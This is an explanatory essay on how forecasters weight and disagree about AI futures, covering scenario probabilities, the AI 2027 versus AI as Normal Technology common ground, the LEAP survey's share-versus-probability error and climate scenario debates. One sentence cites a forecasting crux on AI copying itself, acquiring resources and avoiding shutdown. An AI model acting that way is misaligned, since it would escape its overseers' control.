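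Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013), in *"Reverse Bayesianism"*, propose a rule for people who become aware of something new. Suppose somebody gives three futures probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, then thinks of a fourth and gives it 20%. The rule scales the original three down to 48%, 24% and 8%, keeping their ratio at 6:3:1. If the person later learns that the fourth is impossible, ordinary Bayesian updating restores the original probabilities.

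But a new idea can change how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. For example, a forecaster who realizes for the first time that AI could automate AI research may come to find early arrival much more likely. Because the three periods already cover every date, the idea changes their relative probabilities without adding a fourth period. Karni and Vierø's rule keeps those relative probabilities fixed. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object to the rule for a similar reason in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021).

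Unawareness of a possible future is hard to measure, because asking someone for its probability also tells them about it. An interviewer could avoid this by asking people to list the futures they can think of before showing them any scenarios.

Being unaware of a possible future also differs from knowing about it but not knowing its probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates not knowing a probability with a die. One side definitely has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 (its "belief") and at most 4/6 (its "plausibility"). CSET thinks AI risk involves more of this ignorance than randomness, so probabilities aren't always the best way to describe it. But even calculating this range requires knowing that sides can have stars, and someone unaware of a future wouldn't know to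 include it.

### LeCun and language models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued for years that language models aren't a path to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world works, largely from video and other sensory data, and use that knowledge to plan. Because he expects human-level AI eventually, a scenario set based only on dates can include his view. If the scenarios were based on methods, he would reject the one in which larger language models succeed.

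A low weight describes this rejection well, since LeCun knows about that future and has spent years explaining why he doesn't believe in it. But crossing it out can exaggerate his disagreement with other people. Suppose he gives the scenario a probability of 1% and crosses it out, while two other forecasters give it 5% and 90% and keep it. The set would group the 5% forecaster with the 90% forecaster, although the 5% forecaster's view is much closer to LeCun's.

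People who expect language models to succeed may be more likely to have missed a possible scenario entirely. Someone who has only extrapolated the models' progress may not have considered that a different design could overtake them. LeCun's proposal adds a possible future for that person, whereas LeCun has already considered the success of language models and thinks it unlikely.

### What the authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* agree on

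In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, attended a workshop hosted by CSET. The participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher who also attended, then drafted a joint article, which authors from both sides revised until they all accepted it.

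Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. It can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They agree that before strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology that businesses adopt gradually, and that people whose tasks it takes over will mostly be able to move to other tasks. They also agree that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, the world won't be normal at all.

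Both sides consider it possible that strong AGI will arrive within ten years and possible that it won't, and they largely agree about what each future would be like. They disagree about how likely each is, much as A and B do. When the article came out, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan didn't give a median, but they expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

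Some of the article's agreements hide this difference in the same way as an unweighted scenario set. All the authors thought that strong AGI would "probably" not arrive before 2029, a statement that fits any probability below 50%. *AI 2027* agreed "only barely", so its probability must have been close to 50%, while Kapoor and Narayanan's could have been close to zero. The authors also thought it "possible" that AI would match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, which means only that nobody's probability was zero. None of them would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029.

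The two sides disagree about what AGI is, as well as how probable each scenario is. Kapoor and Narayanan see AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. They don't expect a laboratory to create it by making language models larger. They think it would have to develop through experience in the real world, which would limit how quickly it could improve. They consider the laboratory scenario unlikely partly because they think it rests on a mistaken idea of AGI. A gradual route to strong AGI would fit their theory better, but they say no one can reasonably foresee and plan for where it ends. They don't assign that distant future a probability, even a low one.

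The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes a more extreme view to Kapoor and Narayanan, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". If superintelligence is impossible, its probability is zero, but if the word is meaningless, it doesn't describe any possible outcome, so there is nothing to assign a probability to.

The description comes from opponents, and the joint article doesn't support it well for the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan describe what would follow if strong AGI arrived in that time. The article also quotes their earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learned to improve itself. They seem to think strong AGI is unlikely to arrive that soon, but to be open to changing their minds.

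In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. The joint article shows that people with different worldviews can agree on a definition and on several conditional forecasts, but this took a workshop and repeated redrafting. Without that process, someone answering a survey would probably use their own idea of AGI.

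The two camps also don't cover every view of AI. *Understanding AI as a social technology* presents another, shared by several social scientists, in which large models resemble markets, bureaucracies and printing because they organise knowledge that people already have. A scenario set based on AGI arrival dates would put supporters of this view under "later or never", next to people who think AGI is a sensible but difficult goal. Supporters of the social technology view might say that asking when AGI will arrive is the wrong question.

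### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

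The researchers asked everyone for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and had regular video calls with someone from the other group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Participants and researchers suggested about 250 "cruxes", which were events, mostly by 2030, that might change participants' minds. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four others.

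The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them credited the growing response from governments and the public rather than the sceptics' arguments. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was about 23 percentage points, by only about one point.

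The two groups agreed much more about whether powerful AI would arrive. Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant 88%. The researchers also asked when, if ever, AI would first cause one of several very bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

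| When a very bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median. Both medians are above zero in every row, so a set of these four scenarios without weights would represent the typical member of either group. It would not show that the concerned group placed most of its probability of disaster in this century, while the sceptics placed most of theirs later. The similar thousand-year totals, 40% and 30%, don't show this difference either. Nobody has shown that people can forecast a thousand years ahead, so the table is better evidence of what the groups believed than of what will happen.

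The remaining disagreement probably has little to do with considerations that one group had missed. Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so by the end of May they were likely familiar with anything they hadn't thought of in April, yet their forecasts hardly moved.

Small changes of belief are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had taken part in them, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

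The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational Bayesians who start with the same probabilities can't disagree if their current beliefs and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice.

The two groups started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

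A concerned participant, whom the researchers call Teshi, noticed that the groups also calculated differently. Sceptics listed the steps that would have to happen for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. Concerned participants did the same with the steps needed for humanity to survive. Suppose each list has four steps, and each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The first method gives a 6% chance of extinction, and the second gives a 6% chance of survival. These results can't both be right, but two people who think the same futures are possible could reach them by starting from different lists.

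The concerned participants and the sceptics also trusted different people. If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts at all. One of the seven, Claire, gave catastrophe a probability of one in a billion. In Bayesian terms she accepts that catastrophe is possible, but in practice her forecast is hard to distinguish from a rejection.

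Two other participants, Stella and Vincent, resemble E and F because they had different ideas about how a catastrophe would happen. Both were in the concerned group. Stella gave a 52% chance, and Vincent 35%, that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Vincent thought such growth would mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and put the risk of catastrophe at 60% if it happened and about 14% if it didn't. Stella thought it would mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, partly because the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. She put the risk at 1% with the growth and about 20% without it. If the growth never comes, Stella will be more worried than Vincent, although her overall forecast was lower (about 10%, compared with his 30% or so).

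The study also offers some evidence that people imagine different futures. Blake, a sceptic, thought the concerned group found it much easier to imagine catastrophes than harmless outcomes. Some sceptics expected people and AI to develop together and gradually merge. They could still give a probability to every outcome on the researchers' list, but the future they expected didn't fit neatly into any of the questions.

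## Should scenarios carry probabilities, and can forecasters supply them?

Assigning probabilities to scenarios would reveal disagreements that the scenarios alone hide, but many scenario writers refuse to do it. Climate researchers have argued about this more fully than anyone else. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. Six modelling teams developed them from four storylines about population, trade, technology and the environment. The highest scenario has more than three times the carbon dioxide emissions of the lowest over the century. The IPCC treated all 40 as equally sound and gave none a probability.

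### The argument over the emissions scenarios

In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The range reflects uncertainty about how much people will emit and how strongly the climate will respond. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *What is "Dangerous" Climate Change?* (2001) that policymakers need to know how likely different parts of such a range are. He argued that if the experts gave no probabilities, readers would make up their own, and most readers would know less than the experts.

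Those guesses could easily be wrong. The top of the temperature range requires both high emissions and a sensitive climate. If each has three equally likely levels and the two are independent, the chance that both are at their highest level is one in nine. So even someone who considers all the inputs equally likely shouldn't consider all the temperatures equally likely.

Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper soon supplied their own weights. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (2001), they treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C. Equal weighting gave more influence to storylines with more scenarios. The A1 storyline had 17 of the 40 scenarios and A2 had six, so A1 received about 43% of the weight and A2 15%. Weighting the storylines equally would have given each 25%. The teams had written more versions of A1 to explore different energy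 technologies, without claiming that A1 was likelier.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had led the work on the scenarios, answered Schneider in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated observations, which are impossible for the twenty-first century because it happens only once. They added that social and economic variables depend on each other. Low fertility rarely goes with high infant mortality, for example, so an analyst can't give each variable its own probability and combine them freely. They feared that people would accept experts' invented numbers and stop taking the uncertainty seriously.

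Schneider meant a different kind of probability, a degree of belief. A person can hold one about an event that happens only once, although it is much harder to tell whether that belief was reasonable. The point about dependent variables is correct, but it doesn't rule out probabilities for whole scenarios. An expert who gives A2 a 20% chance isn't combining variables freely, because the storyline already specifies which developments go together.

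Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme raised a harder problem in *Does Climate Adaptation Policy Need Probabilities?* (2004). Emissions depend on what people decide, and people may decide differently after they read the forecast. If an expert gives a high-emissions future a 60% chance and governments respond by cutting emissions, that future doesn't happen, though the forecast may have been sensible. The IPCC avoided part of this problem by leaving new climate policies out of all 40 scenarios, so any probabilities would have been conditional on no new climate policies.

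Granger Morgan and David Keith criticised the scenarios themselves in *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008). They reviewed old energy projections and found that analysts had repeatedly made their ranges too narrow. They argued that detailed storylines make this worse, because a reader with one vivid story in mind has more trouble imagining other ways to reach the same result.

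Morgan and Keith also thought that adding a probability to a detailed storyline would achieve little. A scenario that specifies exact values for population, income and emissions in every decade has practically no chance of coming true. A range of emissions can have a meaningful probability because it includes every path that ends inside it. They suggested that analysts start with ranges of outcomes and then look for as many different ways as possible to reach each one.

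### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Climate researchers later replaced the emissions scenarios with four "representative concentration pathways" (RCPs), again without probabilities. The number in each pathway's name is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that human influence adds to the climate system by 2100. RCP8.5, the highest, came from the upper end of the published projections for a world without climate policy. Climate modellers found it useful because a large change in the climate is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

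Many researchers and journalists then called RCP8.5 "business as usual". Of the four pathways, only RCP8.5 clearly represented a world without efforts to cut emissions, so readers took it as the forecast of what would happen if nothing changed. In *Emissions: the "Business as Usual" Story Is Misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out that RCP8.5 requires a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. They considered this increasingly implausible and asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

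Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy replied in *RCP8.5 Tracks Cumulative CO₂ Emissions* (2020) that the world's total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the pathway's. They still considered the pathway the best guide to the period up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on emissions from land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were likely to fall behind the pathway. Both sides could accept the same figures for past emissions and still disagree about coal in 2080. A pathway can also approximate emissions well until 2050 but poorly for the rest of the century.

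In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018), Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus found more uncertainty about economic growth than earlier studies had assumed. They estimated a more than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. Their figure could be badly wrong, but critics can challenge specific inputs, such as the growth rates or the amount of carbon emitted per dollar of output, which they can't do when a scenario is just labeled "business as usual".

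In 2021 the IPCC noted that recent changes in the energy sector had led researchers to consider such high emissions unlikely, but it still attached no probabilities to its scenarios.

### Which arguments apply to AI

Nobody can repeat the invention of AGI either, but if probabilities required repeated observations, that would rule out every median in this field along with scenario weights. Someone who publishes a 50% date for an automated coder has already accepted probabilities for single events. Forecasters do have a record across many such events. But most of the evidence that some of them are good comes from questions about the next year or so, which is a reason to treat a weight on a scenario for 2045 with much more caution than one for next year.

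Human choice matters at least as much for AI as for emissions. *AI 2040* might describe a treaty thought to have little chance, in the hope that publishing the plan will raise it. A single probability for "superintelligence arrives in 2040" would combine a judgment about the technology with a judgment about governments. *AI 2040* could separate the two by giving the probability of a treaty, and then the probability of each date with and without one. Forecasters who assume "no deliberate slowdown" already estimate the dates without a treaty.

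Morgan and Keith's criticism applies to *AI 2027*. The probability of the full story would be close to zero, but experts could usefully estimate the probability that AI automates AI research before 2030, an event that occurs in *AI 2027* and thousands of other stories.

The climate scenarios were also designed as inputs for simulations, which most AI scenarios are not. A modeller can run RCP8.5 through a simulation of the atmosphere to learn how rainfall would change, however likely those emissions are. Nobody has a comparable simulation of how a society would respond to superhuman AI. Readers of AI scenarios mostly have to use their own judgement, and they are likely to want to know how seriously to take each one. The case for attaching probabilities is therefore stronger for AI than for climate, provided that somebody can supply them.

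### Asking a panel about three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to collect something like weights in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys of the panel, known as LEAP, which then included 339 experts. One question described three levels of capability that AI could reach by the end of 2030, regardless of whether anyone used those capabilities.

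| Area | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI can do about half of freelance jobs that take a person eight hours | AI can do almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but few new solutions to hard problems | Fast improvements from automated laboratories with human assistants | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
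| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Slowly make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes | Do the same in any American home as fast as most people | Also do plumbing repairs, in any home in the world |

According to the original version of the report, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid-progress scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely resemble the slow one, leaving 49% for moderate progress. Half of the experts gave rapid progress between 10% and 30%. Their written explanations differed much more sharply, and one expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged".

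But Murphy and colleagues had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made. The institute plans to put that choice to the panel, or a similar one, in December 2030. An answer of 23% for "rapid" is therefore a prediction that 23% of the panellists will choose it, not an estimate that the scenario has a 23% chance of happening.

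### Why a share isn't a probability

Suppose there are only two options, rapid and slow, and a forecaster is certain that 60% of the panel will choose rapid and 40% slow. The right answers are 60 and 40. Yet this forecaster has no doubt about which scenario will win the vote. Other people could give the same answers for quite different reasons:

| What the forecaster believes about the vote | Average share for rapid | Chance that rapid wins |
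|---|---|---|
| It will certainly split 60/40 for rapid | 60% | 100% |
| 60% chance that everyone chooses rapid, 40% that everyone chooses slow | 60% | 60% |
| 30% chance that 95% choose rapid, 70% chance that 45% do | 60% | 30% |

An uncertain election, for example, needn't have a close result, as the political forecaster Elliott Morris explains in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), a post about the American election of 2024. Giving a candidate a 50% chance of winning is different from predicting that they will get half the vote. A few days before the election, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were less than four points apart in the polling averages of seven states, and a normal polling error in either direction could have given one of them all seven.

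For the scenario question, let p_j be the probability that scenario j really is the best description in 2030. Let s_jk be the share of the panel that will choose scenario k if j is the best description. The expected share for k is

E(share for k) = Σ_j p_j × s_jk

This is certain to equal p_k only if every panellist recognises the right scenario. The two numbers usually differ if some panellists choose wrongly, or if reasonable people can describe the same world differently.

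The pseudonymous forum writer titotal gave an example in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. If the 90% and 20% are instead the shares of panellists who would choose "rapid", the expected share is also 36%. Either way, reporting 36% as the expert's probability of rapid progress would overstate that probability by more than half.

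The calculation also works backwards. If every expert had answered the actual question and expected 90% of panellists to choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% to choose it otherwise, an average answer of 23% would imply only about a 4% chance of rapid progress. If they had expected 60% and 0% instead, the same answer would imply 38%. The experts weren't asked what split they expected, so nobody can convert the 23% into a probability of rapid progress.

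The respondents may not all have answered the same question, either. The question and its scenario descriptions run to three and a half pages, and titotal points out that nothing at the end reminds people what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted that he had misread it. Anyone who made the same mistake and gave a probability would have provided what most readers wanted, but those answers can't be separated from the rest.

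### Why ask about the panel at all?

The institute wants to score its forecasters, but "progress was rapid" is hard to score because people may disagree about it even in 2030. A vote produces a number that forecasts can be scored against. titotal quotes a further argument from Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, about a stubborn expert, Bob, who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob for his own view would reveal only his stubbornness, but he might still predict his colleagues' votes well, and the institute could reward him for doing so.

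Asking people to predict what others will do can work. In polls on American presidential races between 1952 and 2008, voters' expectations about who would win were a better guide to the result than their own voting intentions. When the two pointed to different candidates, the expectations were right 60 times out of 77. But voters know something about how their friends and neighbours intend to vote next month, whereas panellists in 2025 had no such information about how their colleagues would judge the technology of 2030.

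titotal accepts that some questions should be scoreable but doubts that one question can separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of his colleagues. Someone who expects a 50% vote for "rapid" may think that rapid progress is 50% likely and that the panel will recognise it. Another person may think the panellists will choose at random. Their answers are the same, so the question measures a mixture of two beliefs.

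In LEAP's first survey, experts also gave probabilities directly, dividing 100% among six levels of impact that AI could have by 2040, from a "technology of the month" to an event comparable with the rise of humans. They gave a combined 32% chance to the top two levels, the lower of which includes agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. By the spring of 2026 this had risen to 35%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts can evidently supply probabilities when asked, but the institute decided from the start never to score this question because the answer is too subjective. The institute could score its other question, but couldn't read the answers as probabilities.

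### The missing option below "slow"

The mistake came to light after Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised the question in a post that changed another member's mind "quite a lot". Bouchard had started with a different complaint, that even the slow scenario involves a great deal of progress. It has robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, forecast a reliable household robot for mid-2032. Someone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes had no separate option and had to predict votes for "slow", as did those who expected exactly that scenario.

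The original report made this worse by describing the slow scenario as a plateau "at close-to-current levels". A reader would have concluded that experts saw a 28% chance of almost no improvement. But the scenario included robots that do housework and AI that can plan and book a family's holiday, which would have been a considerable improvement in 2025.

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, replied in a personal capacity that the words "best matching" cover the missing cases. The slow scenario is still the closest of the three if progress falls short of it, as is the rapid scenario if progress goes beyond it. Murphy thought the panellists could understand this. The instructions also told them that some abilities might advance faster than others, and to choose the scenario that fitted best overall. More scenarios would have made the survey longer and perhaps the answers worse. Some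 respondents thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

Murphy is right that the three options cover every outcome if people follow the instructions. But a forecaster who expects AI to stall and one who expects household robots would still give the same answer. Bouchard also suspected that calling such an advanced world "slow" would shift people's idea of normal progress, and asking for the "best matching" scenario doesn't address that. To test whether the label has this effect, the institute would have to give some respondents a different set of scenarios.

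Bouchard's own estimate of the chance that AI would have the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030, well under 0.1%, looks much too low for software. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on METR benchmark tasks that take people about three hours. The slow scenario requires AI to complete half of eight-hour freelance jobs, though these are messier than benchmark tasks. Progress in software is much weaker evidence about robots. If software reaches the rapid scenario while robots fall short of the slow one, two panellists could agree on every fact about AI and still vote for different scenarios.

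### What the institute corrected

Murphy accepted early on that the published results should include the "best matching" qualification. Bouchard then noticed the confusion between shares and probabilities but had trouble persuading the institute, and asked titotal to take over the argument. According to titotal, the institute had changed three passages of the report by early December 2025. In the key sentence, the average expert now predicts that 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid progress scenario. The institute made the same change to its forum announcement.

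The correction didn't change the numbers, and no correction could have produced probabilities, because the survey hadn't asked for them. Uncorrected copies of the report, which describe the 23% and 28% figures as "chances", are still online.

Karger objected to calling the error important, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. This is a fair defence of the claim that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies. For example, the median expert predicted that American white-collar employment would grow by 2% by the end of 2030, while Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then. But few of the survey's 18 questions dealt with AI progress as a whole, and the institute had put the scenario result in its summary. The correction left readers without the survey's answer to how likely rapid progress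 was.

In April and May 2026 the institute asked the panel when the rapid scenario would arrive. This is a better question, because someone who expects it in 2045 can say so without first deciding which 2030 scenario is closest. The institute's highlights from that round give the panel's median dates for AGI but no date for the rapid scenario. The AGI dates are a poor substitute because the institute's definition of AGI leaves out robots.

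The panel has since made other forecasts conditional on the scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. These forecasts make sense without probabilities for the scenarios, but combining them into one overall figure requires probabilities. If these were the only two futures, and the medians were averages, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would expect 1.42 million deaths, while someone who gave it an 80% chance would expect 730,000.

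### How to ask for weights

A usable question needs options that cover every possible outcome without overlapping. The institute could meet this requirement by turning the contents of LEAP's scenarios into a checklist of, say, ten abilities, each with a test. The options would be that AI passes 0–2, 3–5, 6–8, or 9–10 of the tests by the end of 2030. Someone who expects progress to stall could then choose the lowest option without also predicting household robots.

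A count also deals with mixed outcomes, such as AI passing all the software tests and failing all the robot tests, because only the total matters. But it gives loading a dishwasher the same weight as curing a cancer. Separate questions about software, research and robots would avoid this, but four levels in each of three areas make 64 combinations, too many for most people to weigh. Whichever rule the surveyors choose, they have to publish it before anyone answers, along with who will run the tests and what happens if the judges disagree.

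The question should then read: "What is the probability of each outcome? Your answers must add up to 100%." It should also state whether to allow for new laws, treaties and deliberate pauses, because forecasters who ignore these would be estimating something different from those who include them.

The format of the answer matters when an option is very unlikely. In research the institute published in 2023, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of events such as a lightning strike. Murphy attributes the gap to the particular difficulty of measuring tiny probabilities, so the format would matter less for options between 20% and 50%. A surveyor can check this by giving two random groups different formats. The same method would show whether people change their weights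 when the surveyor splits one scenario in two.

If the institute still wants to know about the panel, it can ask separately. titotal suggests first asking for the probability of slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute could then ask which scenario is likely to get the most votes, and what share of the panel would recognise rapid progress if it happened. It could publish the probabilities straight away and wait until 2030 to score the predictions about the panel.

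## Do forecasters disagree about which future comes, or about what follows from it?

People who assign probabilities to the same scenarios can still disagree about what would follow from them. One economist may forecast little growth from AI because she doubts that AI will improve much. Another may expect AI to outperform people at most work by 2030 and still forecast little growth, because he thinks businesses will take decades to use it. The probabilities they assign would show this difference, but wouldn't distinguish the second economist from someone who considers rapid progress equally likely and expects it to bring an economic boom.

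In late 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded that people mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) quote him in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Their own survey led them to the opposite view, that people mainly disagree about how a given amount of AI progress would affect the economy.

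### The survey

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey's results usually combine the company staff and policy researchers as "AI experts".

The three scenarios are close to those in the LEAP survey. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person.

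Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match, whereas LEAP's 2025 respondents estimated what share of the panel would choose it. On average, economists gave slow progress 39%, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters averaged 45%, 42% and 13%, and the public 41%, 41% and 18%. The AI experts' medians were 30%, 50% and 15%. Economists differed widely, with a quarter giving slow progress 17% or less and another quarter 60% or more.

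Everyone then forecast the economy, both overall, taking all their beliefs into account, and under each scenario. The table gives the median forecasts for the middle of the century. In each cell, the first number is the overall forecast and the second is the forecast if progress is rapid by 2030. The participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Annual growth, 2045–2049 | Participation rate, 2050 | Wealth of the richest 10%, 2050 |
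|---|---|---|---|
| Latest actual figure | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| Economists | 2.5%; 3.5% | 58.3%; 55.0% | 75%; 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0%; 5.3% | 60.0%; 54.0% | 75%; 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5%; 4.0% | 58.2%; 54.6% | 74.5%; 75% |
| Public | 2.8%; 4.5% | 60.0%; 57.7% | 75%; 80% |

Both the AI experts and the public expected growth above 4% after rapid progress, although the newsletter's summary suggested that only the experts did. The public's median was 4.5%. No group expected anything near the 30% a year that some writers on AI consider possible. Economists mostly explained their modest forecasts by slow adoption, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

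For 2025–2029, the median economist forecast annual growth of 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, which was also the median overall forecast. A weighted average of medians doesn't have to match the overall median, but the result helps explain how economists could expect much better AI and almost ordinary growth. They gave rapid progress a low probability and didn't expect it to change growth very much.

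The conditional forecasts also give a rough idea of how many people might leave the labour force because of AI. Economists expected a participation rate of 59.2% in 2050 if AI progress is slow, about four percentage points higher than if it is rapid. In today's population, that difference is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. Like other comparisons of conditional forecasts, this one doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

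### Comparing two forecasters

An appendix to the paper has an example with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance, and expects annual growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. Their overall expectations are:

A: 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.40%

B: 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.76%

Their expectations differ by 1.64 percentage points. To measure how much of this gap comes from their weights, we can recalculate A's expectation with B's weights. It falls to 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.60%, a change of 1.80 points. But if B adopts A's weights instead, B's expectation rises to 3.84%, a change of only 1.08 points. The results differ because A expects rapid progress to add 6 points to growth and B expects it to add 3.6, so the same change in weights moves A's expectation more.

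Averaging the two answers treats A and B equally. By this average, 1.44 points of the gap come from the weights and the remaining 0.20 from the conditional forecasts, so A and B disagree mostly about which future will come.

The 0.20 is small partly because two differences offset each other. A expects more growth than B in the rapid scenario, which adds 0.50 points to the gap at their average weights. A also expects less growth than B without rapid progress, which subtracts 0.30. With slightly different numbers, the two could have cancelled out, and A and B would have seemed to agree about the effects of AI when they didn't.

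### Dividing the variance into four parts

Comparing two means is easy, but the survey had many forecasters, and most of them also gave a range for each outcome. Karger and colleagues therefore used the law of total variance, the rule that separates uncertainty from disagreement, and applied it to scenarios as well as people. Let Y be the outcome, such as growth. R is 1 if progress is rapid and 0 otherwise, and I is a forecaster picked at random. Then:

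Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | R, I)] + E[Var(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + E[Var(E[Y | R] | I)] + Var(E[E[Y | R] | I])

The first step is to pool the two forecasts within each scenario. A gave rapid progress four times the probability that B did, so A's forecast gets four times the weight in that scenario. The pooled expectation with rapid progress is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.6%. By the same method, the expectation without rapid progress is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4, or 2.24%.

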